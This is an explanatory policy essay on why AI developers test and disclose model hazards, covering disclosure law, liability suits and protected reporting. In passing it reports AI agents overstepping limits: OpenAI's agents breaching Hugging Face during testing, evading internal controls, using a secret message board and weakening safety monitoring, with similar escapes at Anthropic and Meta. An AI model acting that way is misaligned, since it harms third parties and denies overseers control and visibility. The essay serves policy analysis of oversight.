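1. A maker that doesn't test gets s.
2. A maker that tests publishes a good result and gets 100, or hides a bad one and gets s. On average it gets 80 + 0.2s − k.
3. Testing is therefore better when 80 + 0.2s − k is more than s, which simplifies to k < 0.8(100 − s).
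4. The highest that s can be is 80, which is what buyers would pay if they thought nobody had tested. Testing therefore pays, whatever buyers believe, as long as it costs less than 0.8 × 20 = 16.

Once buyers realise that every maker tests, they assume a product without a result is worthless, and s falls to 0. If the test costs 10, each maker then keeps 70 on average, whereas under compulsory disclosure it would skip the test and keep 80. An industry might therefore welcome a disclosure law because it would let every company stop testing without looking suspicious.

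In this version, optional disclosure works perfectly, since silence always means a bad result. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) makes it more realistic by letting the cost of testing differ between firms. Some firms then don't test, and firms with bad results can hide among them. Suppose that half of all firms can test for 10 and the other half can't afford to test. The table compares three rules, and assumes that under the third, buyers know which firms can't test.

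| Rule | Who tests | Price after a good result | Price after a bad result | Price of an untested product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is optional | Every maker that can afford to | 100 | 67 | 67 |
| Makers must publish any test they run | Nobody | No tests | No tests | 80 |
| Makers that can test must do so and publish | Every maker that can afford to | 100 | 0 | 80 |

Optional disclosure lets buyers identify the good products, but worthless ones still sell for 67. Sellers hide no test results under compulsory disclosure, but only because they have none. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, but they couldn't find a simple condition for telling which one is.

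In their model, a firm that must publish its test results still runs some tests, because knowing how risky its product is helps it set a better price. If demand falls linearly as the price rises, the firm gains half as much from a test as society does, so it runs too few.

Hazard evaluations may fit the pessimistic version better, since a low hazard score attracts few customers and a high one mainly adds costs. If there is a 20% chance that a test will oblige a developer to spend 30 on safeguards, the test has an expected cost of 6, even if running it is free. But the developer may badly want to avoid a disaster, and it can't choose suitable safeguards without testing.

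Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list the same danger among the obstacles to reporting in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, so they presumably knew how developers make decisions about testing, but they give no example of a developer dropping a test for this reason. Such an example would be hard to find because a company that avoids testing has little reason to announce it.

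### Why a duty to test helps, and how firms could evade it

Requiring the maker to test as well as disclose removes the problem in the first example. The maker has to pay for the test anyway, so it can't save money or avoid bad news by staying ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should certainly make them disclose what they find.

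They add that regulators rarely know enough to do this. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but don't require tests with a heavier rider or tests of how long the brake cables last. Rules for AI models would probably have larger gaps, because the important tests change with each generation of models.

Firms can also test carelessly. Suppose that a thorough test always detects a worthless product and a careless one never does. If buyers assume that every test is thorough, a maker that tests carelessly can charge 100 every time, while one that tests thoroughly averages 80. Buyers will eventually stop trusting the results, and then thorough makers can't charge 100 either. For AI developers, careless testing would often mean making too little effort to elicit a model's capabilities. A duty to test is therefore much more useful if someone outside the company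 can check how hard the testers tried.

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that when sellers decide what information to produce, simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that raising the pass mark could give buyers better information and reduce spending on wasteful tests. AI developers already report many hazard results in a similar form, by stating whether a model crossed a threshold. A law that lets each developer set its own thresholds may produce many reports of models that passed.

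### What the three sets of rules require

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on frontier models, but only the EU directly requires developers to test them. Its AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's is the RAISE Act. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

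| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California |
| Duty to test | Yes | Only as the developer's own published framework provides | Only as the developer's own published framework provides |
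| Who sees the results | The EU's AI Office gets a full report; the public may get a summary | The public gets a summary; the state gets confidential summaries about internal use | The public and a new state office |
| What the firm may leave out | From the public summary, sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar details |
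| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Under the EU code, a developer sends the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and describes its evaluations, their results, and the access that outside testers had. It also includes randomly chosen examples of the model's answers from each relevant test. With these examples, an official could notice a grading error like the ones OpenAI found when it read Claude's responses. The code requires a public version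 only where it would help to assess or reduce the risks, and that version can be much shorter.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies more on developers' own promises. It requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, checks whether its models have reached them, and uses outside evaluators. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also follow its framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't.

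This requires a developer to run whichever tests it has promised to run, so it can't avoid bad results by quietly skipping one. But it can promise less in the first place, or change its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The state also has more ways to fine a developer that makes detailed promises than one that makes vague ones.

SB 53 may do more to make disclosures honest than to make them detailed. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Unravelling depends on firms being unable to lie, and this ban makes lying riskier. The law also protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities, so if a developer skipped a promised test, its own testers could report it with legal protection.

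California's penalties are small, however. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Building the cyber test with 50 zero-days would cost more than that, so a developer that cared only about money would break a promise to build such a test. By contrast, the EU could fine a developer with €20 billion in yearly revenue up to €600 million.

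The same amendments removed assessments of internal use from public reports. Large developers now summarise them for the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for submitting these summaries confidentially. California therefore gets information that developers are unlikely to share because of market incentives alone, although the public doesn't see it.

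### What developers have filed and published

It is hard to tell how much the laws have changed what developers publish, because a system card counts as a transparency report under SB 53 and most leading developers were already publishing system cards. Anthropic already had a safety policy on similar subjects when it published a framework to comply with the law in December 2025. The law should have made more difference to developers that used to publish late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it requires a summary by launch.

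Most of the evidence behind the 2025 transparency index dates from before SB 53 took effect, so repeating the index would give a useful comparison. If scores rose sharply among companies the law covers but not among others, that would suggest the law had made companies more transparent.

The confidential filings are much harder to assess. The EU's AI Office doesn't publish the model reports it receives, and SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services has to publish a yearly report on incidents, but it will combine the details and leave out the companies' names. New York's law takes effect that same month, so developers haven't had to file anything under it yet.

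No fine under any of these rules appears to have become public by early December 2026. In the best-known complaint, which Fortune reported in February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company's framework therefore required safeguards that OpenAI hadn't applied. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. Because SB 53 enforces companies' own promises, whether a company has broken the law can depend on how those promises are worded.

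Ziosi and twelve coauthors (2026) defend this approach as a way to gather evidence in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. AI changes so fast that governments may adopt poor rules if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait. Letting companies design their own practices while public bodies check their claims should produce information for better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with compulsory transparency, because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. But if companies test less to have less to report, the evidence will be worse, so the approach depends on someone checking the tests as well as the reports. Ziosi and coauthors accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

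California may be moving closer to requiring AI developers to test their models. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the state's 18 November release as next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. If the standards specify which hazards developers must test for and how thoroughly, they would fill the main gap in SB 53.

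### The July incident that California's law missed

In July, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in the largest known failure during testing. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these incidents triggered California's SB 53, and that OpenAI disclosed its own voluntarily. The state said the OpenAI hack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

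The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

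Stealing another company's data doesn't injure anyone. The last category looks closest, since OpenAI's agents evaded internal controls and used a secret message board, but the state evidently didn't think it applied. According to the California Assembly's analysis, amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm. As a result, the law leaves out many near misses, though other developers can learn as much from them as from a disaster.

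The EU code may be broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers should report these within five days, though it is less clear how that applies to a model still in testing.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had originally opposed, to models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes to the law. It had already received bad press for its own incident, so it had relatively little to lose from a rule that made rivals report theirs. The request still supports the view that developers object less to disclosure when their competitors have to disclose too.

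A duty to report incidents can discourage monitoring, just as a duty to publish results can discourage testing. A developer that doesn't monitor its agents won't find incidents it has to report. OpenAI's proposal addresses this by requiring developers to monitor as well as report. A duty to test would address the problem with publishing in the same way.

### Voluntary testing by governments

Governments also get information by testing models themselves, usually with the developer's consent, as CAISI and UK AISI do. Allowing these tests is a bigger concession than sending a report, because the developer can't entirely control what the government finds. Government testing also reduces the problem of careless testing, because the government's staff do their own elicitation.

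Developers' reasons for agreeing are less obvious. The June 2026 executive order also relies on voluntary access, but Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* says it is unclear what companies would give up and gain, which raises doubts about whether the scheme will work. Developers may hope for warnings about flaws, access to secret intelligence or goodwill. Goodwill could be valuable to a company that sells to the government and wants to influence future laws. If goodwill is the main motive, cooperation will depend on politics as well as on the value of the tests.

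A dispute in September shows how politics can affect testing. Developers have usually let UK AISI test their models before release. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relays a Politico report that the White House, through its Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies".

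It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not given the British testers a new model. The companies didn't respond to Kelly's questions, so it isn't clear whether they would otherwise have shared the models. If they would have, the obstacle was a government that wanted to see the results first. Neither of the two opposing views of developers' incentives predicts that.

Having the American and British institutes test a model one after the other is a serious problem when time is short. If the American tests take up most of the period before release, the British institute may have to test a model that the public is already using. It could still find flaws, but too late for the developer to fix them before launch. The two institutes have different staff and methods, so the second may notice something the first missed.

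### The White House accord and the Paris Call

In late 2026, developers made two further sets of promises that fall between a private arrangement and a law. On 29 September, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary, and the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

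The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they have to meet common standards. An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised and tried hard enough to draw out its model's abilities, which would be difficult to judge from a published summary. That would make careless testing less attractive. But a company that hires its own auditor can also choose a lenient one, and the terms Reuters described don't include publishing the auditors' findings or sharing them with other developers.

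The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November comes closer to an exchange between companies. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the US, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

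Shared alerts could be useful if they go to other developers and include enough detail to act on. A warning that agents had escaped a particular kind of sandbox might let another company fix its own sandbox within days. But without a deadline, a company could send its alert months later and still say it had kept its promise. The phrase "where appropriate" also leaves room for doubt about testing, much like the Seoul commitment to share information "as appropriate".

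Requests from individual politicians seem to draw out less information. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of US lawmakers in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' escapes. In September, Casar said that company executives had failed to answer most of his questions, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. At the time, he was introducing a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced models, so the companies may have seen little to gain from helping him. His account is one-sided, because it doesn't explain why they didn't answer.

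Even so, the episode contrasts with the 19 incidents that OpenAI had described publicly by mid-October. A company that publishes its own account decides which incidents to include, how much to say and when. Written questions from lawmakers take away much of that control, though a letter has no legal force unless a congressional committee follows it with a subpoena. Developers may be fairly willing to disclose incidents but still resist letting others decide what they must disclose.

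### Whether results given to governments reach other developers

Very little of what developers tell governments seems to reach their rivals. Under SB 53, California officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention other developers. Other developers could learn from the state's yearly report which kinds of incident are common, though it can't include trade secrets or details that would weaken a company's cybersecurity. They would usually need more detail than that to prevent the same failure.

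The EU code says that developers can save effort by sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but doesn't require them to. Rivals can also read published summaries, which may contain a useful threat model or an unexpected result. These summaries are least likely to include the elicitation and grading details that would help another developer improve its own tests.

Government testers pass on methods more readily than results. A tester that works on several companies' models can learn that one grader is unreliable, or that one style of prompting gets much better performance from a model, and use this when it tests another company's model. That company then benefits from a rival's experience without learning whose it was. UK AISI has also released Inspect, free software that any developer can use to build and run evaluations. CAISI's test of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 used publicly known attacks,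 which others could presumably try on their own models.

Governments could do much more to encourage developers to share evaluation methods. Once American and European regulators accepted the kidney biomarkers, any drug company could use them for the approved purpose. No AI regulator approves evaluation methods in this way. If the EU's AI Office announced that a particular biological test, with a specified amount of elicitation, would satisfy the AI Act, developers would have a strong reason to help design and adopt it. They might also train their models to pass it, so the AI Office would have to keep some test items secret and replace them regularly.

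A regulator could also help sustain an exchange between rivals by making it harder for a firm to withhold findings unnoticed. An official who reads every developer's full report might notice that one company hadn't warned the others about a serious flaw. But confidentiality rules would have to let the official say so, at least to the company concerned.

### The trade-secret objection and tiered disclosure

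Industry groups object that compulsory disclosure puts trade secrets at risk. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, June 2026) described reactions to the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety reports before releasing new models and to report accidents to CAISI. CAISI-licensed organisations would audit the developers, and each violation could cost $1 million. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, an industry group, said the bill's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" could endanger trade secrets and private records.

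This objection is much stronger for elicitation techniques and automated graders than for threat models given in outline and reports of flaws that have already been fixed. It is weaker for information that only an auditor or official sees, although a secret is more likely to leak when more people hold it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group that supports the audits, said that not having the audits would be riskier.

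Supporters of disclosure usually reply that different recipients can get different amounts of information. Kolt and colleagues propose a detailed version of this tiered disclosure:

| Information | Examples | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and use | Training data, computing power, training methods, planned applications | Governments only |
| Risks and harms | Evaluation results, dangerous abilities, incidents and near misses | Governments, participating developers and independent experts |
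| Safeguards | Protections against misuse, monitoring, security practices | Governments, participating developers and independent experts |

Under Kolt and colleagues' proposal, only developers that contribute would receive anything from the others, which should discourage free-riding. Developers could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Reports to other developers could omit the company's name to protect its reputation, though governments would still see it. Kolt and colleagues warn that readers might guess the company from the evaluations, which seems likely when only a handful of developers build the most capable models.

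The tiers would answer much of the trade-secret objection, since a rival would learn that a model had done something dangerous but not how the developer had trained it. But some of the most valuable know-how is hard to assign to a single tier. In their example of biological risk evaluations, Kolt and colleagues would let other developers see the fine-tuning methods and supporting tools that testers used. These are elicitation techniques, so the trade-secret objection would still apply to them. Evaluations of general scientific ability would go only to governments, but a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen partly measures that ability. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and don't offer a precise boundary.

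One adjustment would be for developers to send elicitation details only to governments and auditors, and tell rivals only how many hours testers spent, as in the Frontier Model Forum's fallback for publication. Governments would then need to store the details securely and employ people who can understand them. Developers would also want to know whether the details could be disclosed in damages suits.

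Existing laws already have some tiers of disclosure. SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets from its published documents, but the developer must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, so readers at least know that something is missing. But nobody routinely compares the two versions, so a developer could label an embarrassing result a trade secret and probably not be caught. The auditors in the draft federal bill could make that comparison if the bill let them see the full documents. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the bill's rules would achieve much unless the federal government also hired people to enforce them.

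## Whether legal liability encourages or suppresses disclosure

A developer also has to consider how its test results would look to a jury. People hurt by a model can sue for damages, which could far exceed California's maximum fine of $1 million. This risk gives the developer reason to test its models and warn people about what it finds, but also to avoid putting bad results in writing.

### One test result in a lawsuit

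Suppose a developer tests a filter that should stop its model from helping people make poisons. The filter blocks 98% of dangerous requests that arrive in a single message, but only 80% of those that someone spreads over a long conversation. The developer launches the model anyway. A year later, a user gets instructions this way and injures ten people, who sue for negligence. They have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of care (what a reasonable company would have done), and that this caused their injuries. The 80% figure could matter at four points:

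1. **The complaint.** The victims must allege facts that would make the developer liable. If it published the figure, they can quote it. Otherwise they may have little more than the attacker's chat log.
2. **Discovery.** Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The victims can ask for the test report and for emails about whether to delay the launch.
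3. **Breach.** The figure helps show that the developer knew about the weakness and could foresee the injuries.
4. **Damages.** If the developer consciously disregarded the danger, the jury may add punitive damages to the victims' compensation.

The same figure could help a developer that acted on it. If the developer had strengthened the filter, repeated the test and got 97%, its records would be good evidence of reasonable care. A company also has a duty to warn users about dangers that it knows or should know about and that users wouldn't expect. Publishing a weakness may satisfy that duty.

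A developer that hides a result from the public may still have to hand it over in discovery if it is sued. Secrecy mostly helps by making a suit harder to start. To be sure that a result never becomes evidence, the developer would have to skip the test. It could instead have its lawyers commission the test, since legal advice is privileged, but the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts and might not cover a test that the company would have run anyway.

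A warning is also less useful for some hazards than for others. Suppose a weakness in a model's safety filter is expected to cause $10 million in injuries, and victims would recover 60% of that if the developer said nothing. If publishing the weakness makes suits easier and raises the share to 80%, the developer expects to pay $8 million instead of $6 million. Publishing then saves it money only if the warning prevents more than a quarter of the injuries. A warning about bad medical advice might do that, because the users who read it are the people at risk. But reading a system card can't protect people from being poisoned by someone who used the model. Rival developers could use the warning to fix their own filters, but the duty to warn doesn't normally extend to competitors.

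### How negligence and strict liability reward testing

Strict liability, which applies to defective products, changes the incentive to test because victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a filter has a serious weakness, which would cause injuries costing 100 if it isn't repaired. A test costs 5 and always finds the weakness, and repairing it costs 30. A developer that tests and repairs any weakness it finds expects to pay 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 11. The table assumes that victims recover everything the law allows.

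| Legal rule | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if courts don't expect companies to run the test | 0 | 11 |
| Negligence, if courts do expect it | 20 | 11 |
| Strict liability | 20 | 11 |

In the first row, the developer does best by staying ignorant. Strict liability removes that advantage because the developer pays for injuries whether or not it knew of the risk. But victims often fail to win compensation, especially if they can't prove that they would have avoided injury without the model. If they recover a share r of their losses, a developer that doesn't test expects to pay 20r, so testing saves money only when r is above 55%. A disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer would also leave many victims unpaid.

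Under negligence, a published test and a clear warning are evidence of care. Under strict liability, a warning may not excuse a design that the company could have made safer, so disclosure helps the company more by preventing injuries. An internal report adds less to the company's legal risk under strict liability, because victims don't have to prove carelessness. The report can still support punitive damages, and in California it can support a strict liability claim for failure to warn, which requires that the risk was known or knowable at the time.

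Under negligence law, a developer's liability depends heavily on whether courts expect it to have run a given test. Shared methods matter because courts consider what other companies do, though they don't treat it as decisive. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, an American court held a tug owner liable after barges sank in a storm that working radios could have warned the crews about. Few tug companies supplied radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

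If the leading developers agreed to test their filters with long conversations, a company that followed the method would have a stronger defence in a lawsuit, and one that skipped it would have to justify that choice. Companies that already test thoroughly therefore have a reason to publish their methods and encourage others to adopt them, while companies that test less have a reason to resist such a standard. Even a thorough company may hesitate to publish its most demanding test, because a jury might later ask why it didn't run that test on every model.

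### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, encouraged him and gave him instructions. They claim negligence and strict liability, each for defective design and failure to warn.

The Raines' lawsuit against OpenAI draws partly on tests that OpenAI published. The system card for GPT-5, which came out 19 days before the suit, also contained results for GPT-4o. According to the Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (2025), GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, quotes the family's argument that the single-prompt tests had "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores".

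OpenAI had improved its method, applied it to an older model and published an unflattering comparison, as advocates of disclosure would want. A cautious lawyer might advise the next developer not to retest old models. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, because that could discourage companies from fixing things. But courts often don't extend this protection to later tests, and in California it doesn't apply to strict liability claims at all. The comparison still doesn't prove that OpenAI was careless in 2024, because that depends partly on whether a reasonable developer would have used longer conversations then.

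The Raines also cite OpenAI's own monitoring, which they say flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. A company without this monitoring would have no such record. The Raines allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week so that it could launch a day before a Google event. According to Gizmodo, their lawyer expects to show a jury that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release.

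OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's statement that the chatbot told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. OpenAI also relies on its testing, stating in its court filing that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health tests before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. It also argues that the claims are barred by Section 230, a law that shields online platforms from many suits over users' content.

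A company that uses its tests as a defence will find it hard to keep the details from the other side, but the public may not see them. OpenAI (2025) submitted Adam's full chat transcripts to the court under seal, citing their sensitivity, and judges can also restrict access to trade secrets and dangerous technical material. A lawsuit over a biological hazard might therefore reveal a great deal to the victims' lawyers and expert witnesses but almost nothing to other developers.

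The case has moved slowly. According to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), a judge grouped it with 11 others in February 2026, over the Raines' objection, and paused all 12 until a trial judge took over. The plaintiffs who asked for the grouping expected discovery to involve terabytes of data. In August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

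By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) identifies a central dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. If OpenAI wins, the plaintiffs will rely more on negligence claims, which depend on what the company knew and how well it tested ChatGPT. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

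### Other suits that rely on safety testing

Plaintiffs in several later cases also argue that OpenAI tested too little or ignored warnings from its staff. Fortune (2025) reported seven suits in November 2025 alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation about a single week of testing and adds a claim of negligent undertaking. Under that doctrine, someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. If courts accept the claim, a voluntary promise to run safety tests could create a legal duty to run them well. This would make such promises more believable, but developers might make fewer of them.

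In October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite insiders who said OpenAI was rushing out models without enough safety testing. A developer can reduce its exposure to such claims by publishing precise results instead of general reassurance, but it can also do so by saying less about safety.

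The states also cite OpenAI's own incident report on the July breach of Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. This is probably the closest any of these suits comes to the large-scale hazards that frontier developers test for. OpenAI had published the report voluntarily about three months before the states used it as evidence against the company.

The threat of liability didn't stop OpenAI from disclosing new incidents. On 20 October, six days after the states sued, it described the two cases in which its agents had weakened safety monitoring. However, outsiders can't know whether its lawyers removed details or held back other cases.

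Developers can also defend themselves by arguing that they didn't know enough to act. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A company whose monitoring had flagged the conversations would find that argument harder to make. If a court accepted the argument without asking what a reasonable company would have monitored, it would reward developers for monitoring less closely.

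Few courts have ruled on such claims. In an earlier case against Character.AI, a chatbot company, the judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling didn't decide how much testing a developer owes the public.

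### Bills that would change who can sue

Congress could settle the dispute over whether AI systems are products or services. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in autumn 2025, would classify them as products and let people sue developers whose lack of reasonable care harms them. Reason's commentary *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* objects that the bill would take time and money away from keeping America ahead in AI. The bill's effect on disclosure would depend on how courts applied it. It could discourage testing if courts based liability mainly on what the developer knew, whereas a rule that made developers pay for defects regardless of what they knew would encourage testing.

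Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to give the Energy Department detailed information for testing before deployment. Developers that deployed a model without complying would be fined $1 million a day. They would have less to gain from avoiding their own tests, since the government would run some anyway.

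Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, would protect developers from some suits over mistakes made by professionals, such as doctors, who used their models. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and the specification that governs the model's behaviour. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness. The bill is one of the few proposals that directly reward developers for disclosure, but it concerns professional errors and would do little for victims of a biological or cyber attack. None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

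In September 2026 the Treasury secretary rejected exempting AI companies from liability. A general exemption would have removed developers' fear of what a jury might read. It would also have removed much of the pressure to fix known weaknesses, and victims who couldn't sue couldn't have used discovery to obtain company records. A narrower alternative, tried in both aviation and medicine, is to protect reporting while leaving companies liable for the harm they cause.

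### Protected reporting in aviation and medicine

In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached the other airline. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Later that year it brought in NASA to run the programme, because pilots were more likely to confide in an agency that couldn't punish them. NASA's system began operating in April 1976.

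Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA removes identifying details, then issues alerts and adds selected reports to a public database. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish the people who sent them. If it learns of an inadvertent violation some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, though it can still record the violation. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes, and the programme doesn't prevent passengers from suing an airline.

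In medicine, the law protects reports from lawsuits more directly. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send analyses of errors to a listed patient safety organisation, which studies reports from many hospitals. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain the protected analyses in discovery or use them in court. But the act doesn't protect the patient's medical record, or information that the hospital keeps separately from its safety reporting system. An injured patient can therefore still prove what happened, but may not be able to prove what the hospital later concluded about the cause.

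| | Aviation reporting | Patient safety privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mostly individuals | Mostly hospitals and other providers |
| Main fear that it addresses | Punishment by the regulator | Use of the report in a lawsuit |
| What it protects | The reporter's identity, and often the reporter from penalties | The analysis sent to a patient safety organisation |
| What it leaves exposed | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations | Medical records and other original records |

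The better evidence that legal protection increases reporting comes from aviation. NASA received a few hundred reports a month in the early years and now receives several thousand. Some of that increase is due to growth in air traffic, electronic forms and airlines' own reporting schemes. But people would hardly have reported so many of their own mistakes if they expected punishment.

The medical evidence is weaker. Federal inspectors found in 2019 that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that most of these found it valuable. This doesn't show that staff reported more errors because of the privilege. Many states already protected some internal reviews by doctors, which makes the federal law's effect harder to isolate. Hospitals and patients have also fought in court over whether the privilege covers reports that state law requires. AI developers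 could face the same dispute over records that SB 53 requires them to keep.

### A safe harbour for hazard findings

Some researchers want similar protection for AI developers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what happens when someone discloses a risk before there is a fix for it. The participants suggested a safe harbour for developers, outside evaluators or governments that disclose risks in good faith, and warned that without one these groups might have strong reasons to suppress what they know. They also wanted a trusted third party, independent of government and industry, to help people share information, and cited NASA's aviation system as a model.

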